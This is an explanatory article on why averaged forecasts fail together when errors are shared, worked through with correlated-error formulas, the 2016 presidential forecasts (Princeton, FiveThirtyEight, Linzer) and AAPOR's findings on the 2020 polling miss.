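# When Proven Forecast Ensembles Suddenly Fail: Structural Breaks in Polling, Epidemics and AI Forecasting

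## How combined forecasts work and why they can all fail together

People predicting an election, an epidemic or the progress of a technology usually do better by combining several forecasts than by picking one. Aggregation means combining forecasts of the same quantity into one, by a mean, a median or a weighted formula. The forecasts being combined make up the ensemble, and each one is a member. Poll-tracking websites, public health agencies and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) all use aggregation. The evidence for any particular method is its past record, which can suddenly stop being a reliable guide when something changes and the members start to err in the same direction.

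### What an average of polls does

An election poll of 800 people has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way from chance alone. If one pollster happens to reach a few too many Democrats and another a few too many Republicans, averaging their polls cancels some of the error.

For any set of polls, the squared error of the mean is also never larger than the average squared error of the members. It equals that average minus the members' spread, which is their average squared distance from the mean and cannot be negative. Suppose three polls put a candidate at 48, 51 and 54, and the candidate gets 50. The members' squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their spread around the mean of 51 is 6, and 7 − 6 = 1, which matches the mean's squared error of (51 − 50)².

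Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, tested the mean forecast on the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of professional economic forecasters, which had between 9 and 87 economists per question. The mean beat most of the economists in fewer than 70% of forecasts, and beat all of them in fewer than 2%. With simulated forecasters whose errors scattered evenly around the truth, the mean beat most members almost every time. The real economists' forecasts evidently scattered around a point some way off the truth.

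Averaging forecasts is useful because nobody knows beforehand which economist will do best this quarter, and one picked at random has, on average, a larger squared error than the mean forecast. Reia and Fontanari's conclusion that the wisdom of crowds is much ado about nothing therefore seems a bit harsh. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, note that combinations frequently beat even the best single forecast, partly because each member holds incomplete information. More complicated weighting doesn't help much. Optimal weights exist in theory, but estimating them adds errors, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that the plain average continues to outperform more complicated schemes.

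### The error that averaging leaves behind

A signed error is the forecast minus the outcome with its direction kept, so a poll showing 52 before a result of 50 has an error of +2. Each poll's signed error has two parts: a shared error b, the same for every poll of that election, and an individual error e that belongs to that poll alone. For n polls,

error of the mean = b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

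As n grows, the individual errors cancel, and the error of the average approaches b, the error all the forecasts share. If every pollster misses the same kind of rural voter and so overstates a candidate by 2 points, the average of a thousand polls also overstates that candidate by 2 points.

From one election to the next b takes different values, perhaps +2 and then −1, and this makes the errors of any two polls correlated. Call the standard deviation of a single poll's error s (its typical size) and the correlation between two polls' errors r. In this simple model r is also the fraction of the error variance that the polls share. The variance of the mean adds up n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size r·s², then divides by n², which simplifies to

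variance of the mean = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Take s = 3 points and n = 100 polls. If r = 0, the variance is 9/100 and the typical error of the mean is 0.3 points. If r = 0.3, the variance is 9 × 0.307 and the typical error is about 1.7 points, more than five times as large. More polls barely help:

| Polls averaged | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.3 | Independent polls they are worth if r = 0.3 |
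|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The last column is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which can never exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same 1/r ceiling for committees that decide by majority vote. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works through a panel of twelve evaluators with similar training, whose personal biases correlate at 0.9. The panel's verdicts are much steadier than one member's, because random noise drops to 0.29 of its individual level, but the panel removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent people would.

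Given this formula, the remedy is to lower r by making the members differ. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) models a team of three AI forecasters reading documents that each carry some error. Giving half the documents to all three and splitting the rest among them cuts the variance of the team's error by 17%, compared with having each forecaster read the same number of documents from one shared set. The gain is modest, and pollsters have less freedom to differ because they all have to reach the same electorate.

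In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 state-level US races between 1998 and 2014. The typical poll missed by about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most reported margins of error imply. Ignoring direction, the error shared by all polls of a race averaged 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governor's races and 1.2 for presidential races. As a check, they ran the same model on simulated polls with no shared error, and it estimated only 0.2 points. If shared errors follow a bell curve, these figures put r at about a third for presidential polls and about a half for Senate and governor's polls, so the 0.3 in the table is not pessimistic.

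"Twice the margin of error" has since become a popular but poor rule of thumb. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, objected that bias does not shrink as samples grow, so a huge poll with a tiny stated margin can be further off than a small, careful one. Gelman, who co-wrote the study of the 4,221 polls, agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary, not a general principle.

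Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share errors because pollsters draw on similar lists of people, use similar questions to guess who will vote, and correct in similar ways for people who don't answer. An unexpected surge of young voters then throws all the polls off together. The same problem can affect several contests at once. The shared errors for two different offices in the same state had correlations between 0.39 and 0.50.

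### Thousands of polls, six observations

Validation means checking a forecasting method against outcomes that are already known. Polling averages are hard to validate, even with thousands of polls, because the polls come from few elections. If the record holds 3,000 polls from six elections, it contains 3,000 draws of individual error but only six draws of the error shared by polls in the same election. Averaging removes the individual error but not the shared error, so the shared error is the one validation needs to measure.

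Six elections give little information about how large shared polling errors can get. If the six shared errors had a typical size of 1.6 points, a 95% confidence interval for the true typical size would run from about 1.0 to 3.5 points. Even if nothing changes, about three-quarters of six-election runs will contain no miss of a size expected once in twenty elections. Treating the worst miss on record as the worst case is therefore usually too optimistic, and treating the 3,000 polls as independent is far too optimistic. The Princeton Election Consortium was nearly certain of a Clinton victory in 2016 in large part because its model allowed for too little shared error.

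Breaking the results down by state helps less than one would hope. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give the variance of a method's measured accuracy over N states and T elections as

σ²(1 − r)/(N × T) + σ²r/T

where σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong call and r is now the correlation between calls in the same year. More states shrink only the first term. With 50 states, six elections and r = 0.3, the 300 state results carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and no number of extra states or counties could push that past 20. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, make the same point about ten elections and 500 state results. They add that a 1-in-20 presidential miss should turn up only once in 80 years.

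Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who calls three winners out of four, as FiveThirtyEight had done over four elections, would need 24 elections, or 96 years, for a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, replies that a variety of statistical methods can evaluate forecasts within a reasonable time, and that forecasts that have survived many election cycles are probably informative. Berry has a point, because counting winners is a crude test. Gelman and colleagues point out that every election, even a landslide, provides information for evaluating a forecast of vote share. But under any scoring rule, there is still only one new national polling error every four years.

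All of this assumes that the next election will resemble the old ones. A regime is a period in which the relation between forecasts and outcomes stays roughly stable, and a structural break is the point at which one regime ends and another begins. Suppose a commuter's bus has taken about 25 minutes every weekday for two years, and then the city closes a bridge on the route. The old timings predict the journey well while the bridge is open, but they don't show how long it takes once the bridge is closed. Similarly, the sample size for judging how an ensemble behaves across a break is the number of past breaks in its record, which is often one or none.

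### Why agreement is weak evidence

Twenty polls that share a bias b can land within a point or two of each other and all be wrong. Subtracting one poll from another cancels b, so the difference between them depends only on their individual errors. Close agreement is therefore equally likely whether b is zero or five points.

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, express the uncertainty of a forecast as the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks that hit everyone. How well disagreement works as a stand-in for uncertainty then depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting. This helps explain why Reia and Fontanari found, in the economists' survey, that wider disagreement went with larger errors of the mean. Disagreement does carry some information about how hard a question is,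 so a wide spread is a reason to worry, but a narrow spread is a much weaker reason for confidence, particularly when conditions may have changed.

Close agreement can also come from herding, where pollsters adjust their numbers to match their competitors'. Before the 2024 presidential election, most swing-state polls had the two candidates within the margin of sampling error. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), tested for herding and found no evidence of it. Polls can still share an error when pollsters don't copy each other. The 2024 polls overestimated Kamala Harris's support among Hispanic voters, and Donald Trump won all seven swing states.

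### Where a break can occur

The relation between forecasts and outcomes can change in three places, and each leaves different traces.

The process being forecast can change, as when voters make up their minds later than they used to or a virus mutates. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) estimates that about 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania chose a presidential candidate in the final week. In Wisconsin, these late deciders favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. A poll taken two weeks before the election could have measured opinion perfectly and still missed the result.

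The way a process is measured can also go wrong. The 2016 polls sampled too many college graduates, and many pollsters did not correct for this by weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches a target population. In 1948, every major poll that filled demographic quotas instead of sampling at random wrongly showed Thomas Dewey beating Harry Truman. But a change in measurement does not always produce a break. Response rates to US surveys fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, yet Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found no consistent trend in the polls' shared error over roughly that period.

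Finally, the pool of forecasters can change so that their errors become more correlated. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (Lee and Seregina, 2024) studies the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who tend to overstate or understate growth together because they work from the same public information. Their forecasts move together especially strongly in crises. Under the variance formula, if s stays at 3 points and r rises from 0.3 to 0.6, for example because pollsters all adopt the same voter file, the typical error of a 100-poll average rises from 1.7 to 2.3 points, even though each pollster's track record looks as good as before.

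Breaks also make comparisons with the past unreliable. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and a base rate is how often an event happened within that class. A family estimating the cost of a new kitchen might use the neighbours' kitchens as its reference class and the share that went over budget as its base rate. If the neighbours all renovated before building costs doubled, that share is still correct, but their kitchens are no longer comparable.

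### A break or an unlucky draw

Large misses happen, though rarely, even when nothing has changed, so a single one does not show that something has. Anyone looking at it has to decide whether a change or chance is the better explanation.

Some made-up but reasonable numbers show how hard it is to tell from one miss whether a break has occurred. Suppose the shared error has had a typical size of 1.6 points, there is a 10% chance of a break before any given election, and a break doubles the typical size. A 3.3-point miss by the polling average would be roughly a 1-in-20 event without a break. But a miss near that size is only a little more than twice as likely after a break as without one, so the probability of a break rises from 10% to about 20%. A 5-point miss raises it to about 68%, which still leaves nearly one chance in three that nothing has changed. These results depend heavily on the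 assumed 10% chance and the assumed effect of a break, and one miss provides almost no evidence about either.

Against a longer record, a miss often looks more like bad luck than a structural break. After the 2016 miss, Jennings and Wlezien studied polls from many countries and elections up to 2017 and found that the recent performance of polls was not unusual, and that errors were if anything getting smaller on average. An international average could still easily hide a break in one country or one kind of contest.

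The direction of successive misses is more useful for detecting a break than the size of any one miss, because a lasting shift pushes errors the same way each time. But if errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, three misses in a row will share a direction by chance one time in four, and five in a row one time in sixteen. Formal statistical tests can only partly shorten the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a break and the moment a test detects it. An epidemic forecaster with weekly data collects five outcomes in just over a month, while five presidential elections span sixteen years.

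## The 2016 presidential forecasts

Donald Trump won the US presidential election of November 2016, but just before the vote every leading poll-based forecast had favored Hillary Clinton. FiveThirtyEight, the website of the forecaster Nate Silver, gave her a 71% chance. The statistician Drew Linzer, whose model ran on the political site Daily Kos, gave her 88%. HuffPost gave her 98%, and the Princeton Election Consortium, a blog by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave her more than 99%, according to a New York Times comparison reproduced in the course notes *Statistical Models and Uncertainty*.

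The forecasters used almost the same polls. Brookings' *What do the models say about who will win in November?* (2016) compared four of the models that autumn. Three took their polls from the HuffPost Pollster collection, and FiveThirtyEight gathered its own. The models differed mainly in how large a shared polling error they allowed for.

A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to its winner. Clinton won the national vote by 2.1 points but lost the Electoral College after Trump narrowly took Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. AAPOR's official review, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal et al., 2017), reports that the final state polling averages on RealClearPolitics had Clinton winning by only 272 electoral votes to 266, so one more state would have elected Trump.

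Unless stated otherwise, the errors below are in the margin, the gap between the two candidates' vote shares. A poll that overstates one candidate's share by a point usually understates the other's by about a point, so the error in the margin is roughly twice the error in either candidate's share.

### How the Princeton model reached 99%

Two days before the vote, Wang (2016) explained the calculation in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* The model covers 56 contests: the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five congressional districts that award their own electoral votes. For each contest, it uses the median of the recent polls and its standard error to calculate the probability that Clinton is ahead.

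It then combines the 56 probabilities into a distribution over every possible total from 0 to 538 electoral votes. Suppose there were only two states, and Clinton had a 0.8 probability of winning the first, worth 10 votes, and a 0.6 probability of winning the second, worth 20. She would get no votes with probability 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4), 10 votes with probability 0.32, 20 with 0.12 and 30 with 0.48. Each additional contest splits every total in two, depending on whether she wins or loses it, until all 56 are included. The method had an excellent record. In 2008 it predicted 364 electoral votes for Barack Obama, who won 365.

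Multiplying probabilities like this treats the states as independent, which they aren't. Wang handled shared error separately with the Meta-Margin, his term for how far all the state polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. On 6 November it was Clinton +2.6, so she would lose if the state polls all overstated her margin by more than 2.6 points.

The last step is to estimate how far the result might land from the Meta-Margin. Wang assumed that this final error follows a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than the usual one, so that it allows for more large misses. Its width depends on a single number, the scale s. For a Meta-Margin M, Clinton's chance of winning is

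P = 1/2 + (1/π) × [x/(1 + x²) + arctan x], where x = M/(s√3)

With M = 2.6 and s = 1.1, x is 1.365, the bracket comes to 1.415 and P is 0.95. Changing only s gives very different forecasts from the same polls:

| Scale s, in points | Clinton's chance of winning | Where the scale comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | Second figure in Wang's post |
| 0.8 | 97.6% | First figure in Wang's post |
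| 1.1 | 95.0% | Wang's "less aggressive" alternative |
| 3 | 77.5% | Roughly what the model assumed in the summer |
| 4 | 71.9% | Wang's later estimate of FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty |
| 5 | 68.1% | A miss Wang considered unprecedented |

Wang's post prints the scale as "0.8% 0.5%", which looks like a correction that has lost its strike-through. Commenters at the time quoted 0.8, so Wang probably wrote that first. But the model itself very probably used 0.5, because 0.8 gives Clinton a 97.6% chance of winning and only 0.5 gives the 99% or more shown on the site just before the vote. Trump's chance is 0.7% with a scale of 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.8, more than three times as high.

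The fat tails did help, because a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have put the chance of a miss large enough for Clinton to lose at about one in ten million. But the scale was several times too small, and no choice of curve could make up for that.

### Where the scale came from

Wang had very little data from which to estimate the scale. Over the previous six presidential elections the Meta-Margin had missed by 0.6 points, which he called really small. He described choosing the scale as "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly." In an update to the post he accepted 1.1 as more reasonable, but he left the headline forecast unchanged because he thought it improper to change the calculation so late. On election morning, Wang's *Final Projections 2016* gave a Meta-Margin of 2.2 and, using the revised scale, a 93% chance of a Clinton win. The formula above also gives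 93% for those inputs.

Wang also argued that the model measured correlated error automatically, because unrelated errors in different states mostly cancel and any remaining day-to-day movement in the Meta-Margin must be shared by the states. This method captures shared changes in the polls but misses a constant bias, which produces no movement. If every state poll had overstated Clinton by three points from June to November, the Meta-Margin would have had the same ups and downs but been three points too high.

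The polls' steadiness in 2016 therefore did not show that they were accurate, but it did affect the forecast. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Sharpening the 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016), Wang asked whether the campaign would resemble the volatile ones of 1952–1992 or the calmer ones of 1996–2012, and chose the calmer period because opinion had been relatively stable.

The model had been more cautious earlier in the campaign. In a reply to a reader on the Princeton Election Consortium blog that December, Wang said he had assumed an error of 3 points months before the vote and set it to shrink over time. Some shrinking makes sense because voters have less time to change their minds as the election approaches. But pollsters who can't reach certain voters in August probably can't reach them in November either. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured how polling error changed over time,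 using 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of races between 2004 and 2012. The typical error fell early in the campaign and then levelled off, with little difference between polls taken a month before the vote and polls taken a week before.

Wang could also have treated the scale as uncertain. A forecaster who was 75% sure that it was 0.5, but allowed a 25% chance that it was 4, should have put Clinton's chance of winning at 0.75 × 99.3% + 0.25 × 71.9%, or about 92%, rather than 99%.

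Some readers saw the problem, including one who signed as Bill and asked under Wang's post what would happen if many pollsters misjudged turnout in a similar way and Trump did better than his polls in the industrial Midwest. The morning after the election, Wang (2016) admitted in *Looking ahead* that he had underestimated the correlated error by a factor of five, and added, "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure." That factor is the only evidence that fits a scale of 0.8 better than 0.5, because five times 0.8 is 4 points, about FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty.

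In *A final snapshot and (House) prediction, 2024*, Wang compared the Meta-Margin with a hypothetical systematic error of 1.5 points, larger than the one he used in 2016. In the 2016 formula, a scale of 1.5 would still have given Clinton a 91% chance of winning.

### Why FiveThirtyEight was less sure

FiveThirtyEight (2016) simulated elections in which the national polls could all be off in the same direction, and polls of particular regions or groups of voters could also be off. In one simulation Clinton might underperform throughout the Midwest, and in another white evangelicals might turn out in huge numbers for Trump. She lost her Electoral College lead in many of these simulations because underperforming in one Midwestern state usually meant underperforming in the others.

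If Florida and Ohio were each roughly a coin toss, and their errors followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.7, Trump's chance of winning both was about 37%. One reader of Wang's post argued that Trump could not possibly have a 30% chance, because he needed both states and so his chances were at most one in four. That would be right only if the two states were independent. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) made the same general point the day after the election, that the probability of several upsets is much higher than the product of the individual probabilities.

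Simply Statistics also credited FiveThirtyEight with anticipating the direction of the error, because its adjustments to the raw polls favoured Trump by about 1.5 points on average. Linzer disagreed, arguing that the model put less trust in the polls and so widened the range of outcomes in both directions. The Princeton formula supports Linzer, because with the same Meta-Margin of 2.6 and a scale of 4 points it gives Clinton 72%, almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's number, without any tilt toward Trump. Wang also concluded that the two sites had very similar margins and differed in their uncertainty.

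### Linzer's case for weakly correlated errors

Unlike many commentators, Linzer considered the danger of a shared error, and he explained why he thought it was small in the final forecast on his website, Votamatic. He returned to the subject after the election in *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016). His model combined nearly 1,400 state polls with political and economic background factors. It gave Clinton a 96% chance of winning after the first debate and later predicted that she would win 323 electoral votes.

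Before the vote, Linzer wrote that Trump could still win, but only if the polling error was very large and very consistent across states. He thought that was unlikely, based on past elections such as 2012. The polls that year underestimated Obama slightly on average but overestimated him in 22 states. In the 15 close states, the polling averages came within one point of the margin in seven and missed by more than three points in only one. Obama beat the polls in eight of the 15, and Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, beat them in seven.

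This was sensible evidence, but it all came from one election. Mixed errors in one year show that the shared error was small compared with the states' individual errors that year, but not how large it can get in another. Even the 2012 results were less reassuring than they looked, because Kennedy and colleagues found that the state polls overstated Romney's margin by 2.3 points on average. With a shared error of that size and individual state errors of around 3.5 points, about a quarter of states would still miss in the opposite direction.

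In 2016 the errors were much more one-sided. Linzer's polling averages showed Clinton ahead by 7 points in Michigan, by 5 in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and by 2 in Florida and North Carolina. Trump won all five states, which had 90 electoral votes in total. He also came close in Minnesota, where Linzer's average showed him 9 points behind. On average across all states, Trump's margin was 5 points better than the polling averages had indicated.

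Linzer then checked whether a couple of bad pollsters were to blame. Two firms, SurveyMonkey and UPI/CVoter, had supplied 29% of the polls, and in many states at least half came from one of the two. When he deleted every poll by both firms and reran the model, the results barely changed. Deleting members of an ensemble removes their individual errors but leaves any error they share with the rest, so this is good evidence that the problem was industry-wide.

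### What the polls up to 2014 could have told forecasters

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' study of 4,221 state polls appeared in 2018, but its data end in 2014, so forecasters could have done much the same calculation before the 2016 election.

The study's model treats each poll as a draw from a bell curve centred on the actual result plus a bias specific to that race, which may change as election day approaches. The variance is the sum of the random sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n for a poll of n people with a share of p, and a term for everything else that makes polls of the same race differ. With many polls of each race, the model can separate their shared bias from the scatter around it. Margins of error based on random sampling alone should have contained the result 95% of the time, but did so for 88% of presidential polls and 73% of Senate polls.

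The study measures errors in a candidate's share of the two-party vote, so its average shared bias of 1.2 points in presidential races means about 2.4 points on the margin. If such biases follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3 points. This allows a rough check of the state forecasts that Daily Kos (2016) published using Linzer's model, which gave Clinton an 88% chance in Florida, where the polls had her ahead by 46% to 45%. With shared errors of that size, a one-point lead implies about a 63% chance of winning, and the two-point lead that Linzer reported afterwards implies about 75%. The article also rated several states with leads of four points or more as 99% safe, but a four-point lead implies only about 91%.

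The check is crude because it groups battlegrounds with states that pollsters rarely surveyed, and it leaves out any error in the polling average besides the shared bias, which makes the leads look safer than they were. The study also cannot determine how strongly the biases of different states are correlated within one year. But the Daily Kos article itself identified an industry-wide polling error on the scale of 1948 as what could beat Clinton. A considerably smaller error was enough, because Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the three decisive states, by a combined 77,744 votes.

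### What went wrong in the polls

Kennedy and colleagues found that the national polls did well. They missed the margin by 2.2 points on average, compared with 4.4 points for all elections since 1936 and 2.7 for those since 1992. When errors in opposite directions are allowed to cancel out, the polls overstated Clinton's margin by 1.3 points on average.

State polls were much less accurate than national polls. The 423 state polls from the final two weeks missed the margin by an average of 5.1 points, compared with 3.2 to 4.6 points in the previous four elections. On average they overstated Clinton's margin by 3.0 points, and by 6.5 in Wisconsin. Wang had left national polls out of the Princeton model because he considered state polls more accurate.

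The review attributes part of the miss to voters who decided late. According to exit polls, which are themselves surveys, late deciders favoured Trump, improving his margin by 4.3 points in Wisconsin, 2.3 in Pennsylvania, 2.0 in Florida and 1.4 in Michigan. In Wisconsin this could account for about two-thirds of the polling error. If these voters had split evenly, Clinton might have won Wisconsin and Florida, but probably not Michigan or Pennsylvania.

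A second source supports the same conclusion. The Pew Research Center interviewed the same 1,254 voters before and after the election. About 11% reported a different choice afterwards, which is normal, but this group favoured Trump by 16 points. The largest such tilt in the four previous elections was 7 points. The interviews can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who had hidden their support for Trump, but several other tests found no sign of such "shy" voters. In live telephone polls of battleground states, for example, Trump beat his poll numbers by 1.4 points and Republican Senate candidates beat theirs by 1.3, although few people would have been embarrassed to support the Senate candidates.

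The other main explanation is that samples not weighted by education contained too many college graduates. This did little harm in 2012 because the most and least educated voters both favoured Obama, so the extra people with postgraduate degrees made up reasonably well for the missing voters who had not gone to college. In 2016 support for Clinton rose steadily with education, so the same imbalance overstated her support.

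The University of New Hampshire's poll is an example of a proven method that suddenly failed. Its director, Andrew Smith, had never weighted by education because doing so had made no difference, and he told the committee that the poll had consistently been the most accurate in the state. Its last poll in 2016 had Clinton ahead by 11 points, and she won by 0.4. Weighting the same interviews by education produced a tie. The same correction to Michigan State University's poll cut Clinton's lead only from 17 points to 10 in a state she lost by 0.2, though most of those interviews took place before mid-October.

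Few state pollsters weighted by education. Only 18% of the final polls in Michigan and 27% in Wisconsin did, compared with 52% of national polls. Forecasters could have learned at least some of this by asking pollsters how they weighted. Anyone with the interview data could also have seen the growing gap between graduates and other voters before the election. But the lack of education weighting can't explain all of the polling error. Among five online pollsters that covered the same seven contests, the three that weighted by education did about as badly as the two that didn't.

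### A new regime or an ordinary miss

Part of the 2016 failure looks like a structural break. The link between education and voting changed shape, so the common practice of not weighting polls by education stopped working. The late swing was also unusual, because polling errors in earlier elections had barely changed over the final month. Someone who had validated the unweighted polls on 2012 would have learned little about how they would do in 2016.

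The overall size of the error, however, was not very unusual. Kennedy and colleagues give the average signed error of state polls in five elections, where a positive error means the polls overstated the Democrat. It was −1.9 points in 2000, +0.8 in 2004, −0.1 in 2008, −2.3 in 2012 and +3.0 in 2016. The 2016 error was nearly twice the typical size of the first four, which was about 1.5 points. If all five errors came from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the chance of an error of at least 3.0 points in either direction would be about one in eight, allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from four elections. That chance is too high to establish a break, but four elections are too few to rule one out.

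The 2016 result looks much more unusual against the Princeton record. A shift of about one point toward Clinton in the decisive states would have elected her, so the final Meta-Margin, which had her ahead by 2.2 points, was off by about 3. With a scale of 0.5, a miss that large in either direction should happen about once in a hundred elections. The average of the state polls was only moderately worse than usual, so it seems more likely that the Meta-Margin had been unusually accurate in the six elections used to set the scale than that 2016 was such a rare event.

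Polling errors may also have changed more slowly. *Electoral predictors of polling errors*, which covers 9,298 polls in 367 US Senate elections between 1990 and 2022, reports a trend toward smaller but more uniform errors. If that trend is real, a forecaster who assumed that errors still cancelled out as much as before would gradually become overconfident, even without a sudden break.

Linzer's defence was that "no reasonable poll-based presidential forecasting model could have predicted a Trump victory." He is right that Clinton led in the polls and that a model that took them at face value would have favoured her. But a forecaster could have improved on a 99% chance for Clinton without predicting a Trump win. FiveThirtyEight gave her 71% using nearly the same polls, and without knowing about the education problem, because it allowed for shared errors as large as polls had produced before.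 Linzer had noted another warning sign in his own forecast: unusually many voters were undecided or backing minor candidates, as many as 12% on the eve of the election. He conceded afterwards that this should have added uncertainty to most forecasts, including his.

The result is stronger evidence against the more confident forecasts. Trump's win was about 40 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under one that gave Clinton 99.3%, which is strong evidence against Princeton's level of confidence. It was only about 2.4 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Linzer's 88%, so one election is weak evidence that 71% was the better forecast.

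Ordinary shared error is enough to explain why the most confident forecasts failed, while the education shift helps explain which states' polls missed and why they missed together. Pollsters could not see whether the change would last until 2020. Many more of them weighted by education that year, but their polls overstated support for the Democrat again, and AAPOR (2022) found that national popular vote polls had their largest error in 40 years.

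## The 2020 presidential polls

By November 2020, when Joe Biden beat Donald Trump, most pollsters had adopted the best-supported fix from 2016, weighting by education. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues) found weighting details for 317 state polls from the last two weeks of the campaign, and 92% of those polls weighted by education, which few state polls had done in 2016. Yet the 2020 polls overstated the Democrat's margin by more than the 2016 polls had, both nationally and in the states.

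### A larger error in the same direction

AAPOR set up the task force in October 2019, a year before the election. Political scientist Josh Clinton chaired it, and its 19 members came from universities, polling firms and news organisations. The task force collected every public poll it could find, 2,858 in total, and measured the accuracy of those from the final two weeks. In the table, positive signed errors again favour the Democrat.

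| Average error on the margin, in points | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| National polls, ignoring direction | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| National polls, signed | +1.3 | +3.9 |
| State polls, ignoring direction | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| State polls, signed | +3.0 | +4.3 |

The typical state poll was no further off in 2020 than in 2016, but the errors cancelled less, so the average of all the state polls was 1.3 points further off. If the errors follow a bell curve, these averages imply that state polls scattered around their common error by about 5.6 points in 2016 and 4.5 in 2020. The common error would then account for about 22% of the average squared error in 2016 and 48% in 2020.

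Polls of Senate and governor's races did worse, overstating the Democrat's margin by 6.0 points on average. Mixing methods helped little because every mode of interviewing erred in the same direction. The average error ranged from 2.4 points for polls that combined telephone and online interviews to 6.0 points for live calls to randomly generated numbers. The combined polls are weak evidence for their method, since a single firm conducted nearly half of them and only 56% had the eventual winner ahead, compared with 82% of online polls.

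Polling errors were largest in the states where Trump had the most support. The polls overstated Biden's margin by 5.3 points in states Trump had won by more than five points in 2016, compared with about 3.5 points in states Hillary Clinton had won by more than five.

### What the task force ruled out

Late deciders were an important reason for the 2016 polling error, but there were few of them in 2020. In the national exit poll, about 5% of voters said they had chosen in the last week. They favoured Trump by 16 points, which moves the overall margin by only 0.8 points. In most of the battleground states the task force examined, late deciders favoured Biden.

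As in 2016, Trump's supporters do not seem to have lied about their choice, since the polls missed by more in contests that did not involve him. Clinton and colleagues also matched respondents to official turnout records and found that Biden's and Trump's supporters who said they would vote did so at almost the same rate (94% and 93% in Arizona, for example). The 23 late polls that reported the split between early and election-day voters got it about right.

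To check whether the polls had the wrong mix of people, the task force reweighted the original interviews from 19 telephone polls so that each poll matched the certified result. The shares of each age, race, gender and education group barely changed. In one national poll, the share of college graduates stayed at 39.1%, but the share of Republicans, including people who lean Republican, had to rise by 4.0 points and the share of Democrats had to fall by 3.5 points.

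This makes it likely that Trump's voters were less willing to take part in polls than Biden's. Trump had called the polls fake, and the task force suggested that his strongest supporters may have come to see refusing a pollster as a political act. The 46 late state polls that weighted by party and the 22 that weighted by how people recalled voting in 2016 were no more accurate than the 249 that did neither, although such weighting seems the obvious remedy. Weighting by recalled vote became common in later elections.

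### Why weighting by party can fail

Weighting relies on the assumption that the people in each group who answer a poll resemble those who don't. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, a 2024 analysis of polling error, notes that the task force's findings cast doubt on this assumption.

A hypothetical electorate of 10,000 voters shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. Half are Democrats and half are Republicans, and 10% of each party votes for the other party's candidate, so the race is tied. The poll's response rate is 7% among Republicans who support Trump and 10% among everyone else.

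| Group | Voters | Response rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats for Biden | 4,500 | 10% | 450 |
| Democrats for Trump | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Republicans for Trump | 4,500 | 7% | 315 |
| Republicans for Biden | 500 | 10% | 50 |

The raw sample has 500 Biden supporters and 365 Trump supporters, a Biden lead of almost 16 points. It also has 500 Democrats and 365 Republicans. The pollster knows that the parties are the same size, so each Democrat counts as 10 voters and each Republican as 13.7. Biden then gets 4,500 + 685 = 5,185 votes and Trump gets 500 + 4,315 = 4,815. Weighting by party removes about three-quarters of the error, but the poll still shows Biden ahead by 3.7 points in a tied race, close to the real national error of 3.9.

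The rest of the error remains because about 14% of the Republicans in the sample support Biden, compared with 10% of all Republicans. Multiplying every Republican's weight by the same number can't change that percentage. Weighting by past vote fails for the same reason if the 2016 Trump voters who answer polls are more likely to have left him than those who don't.

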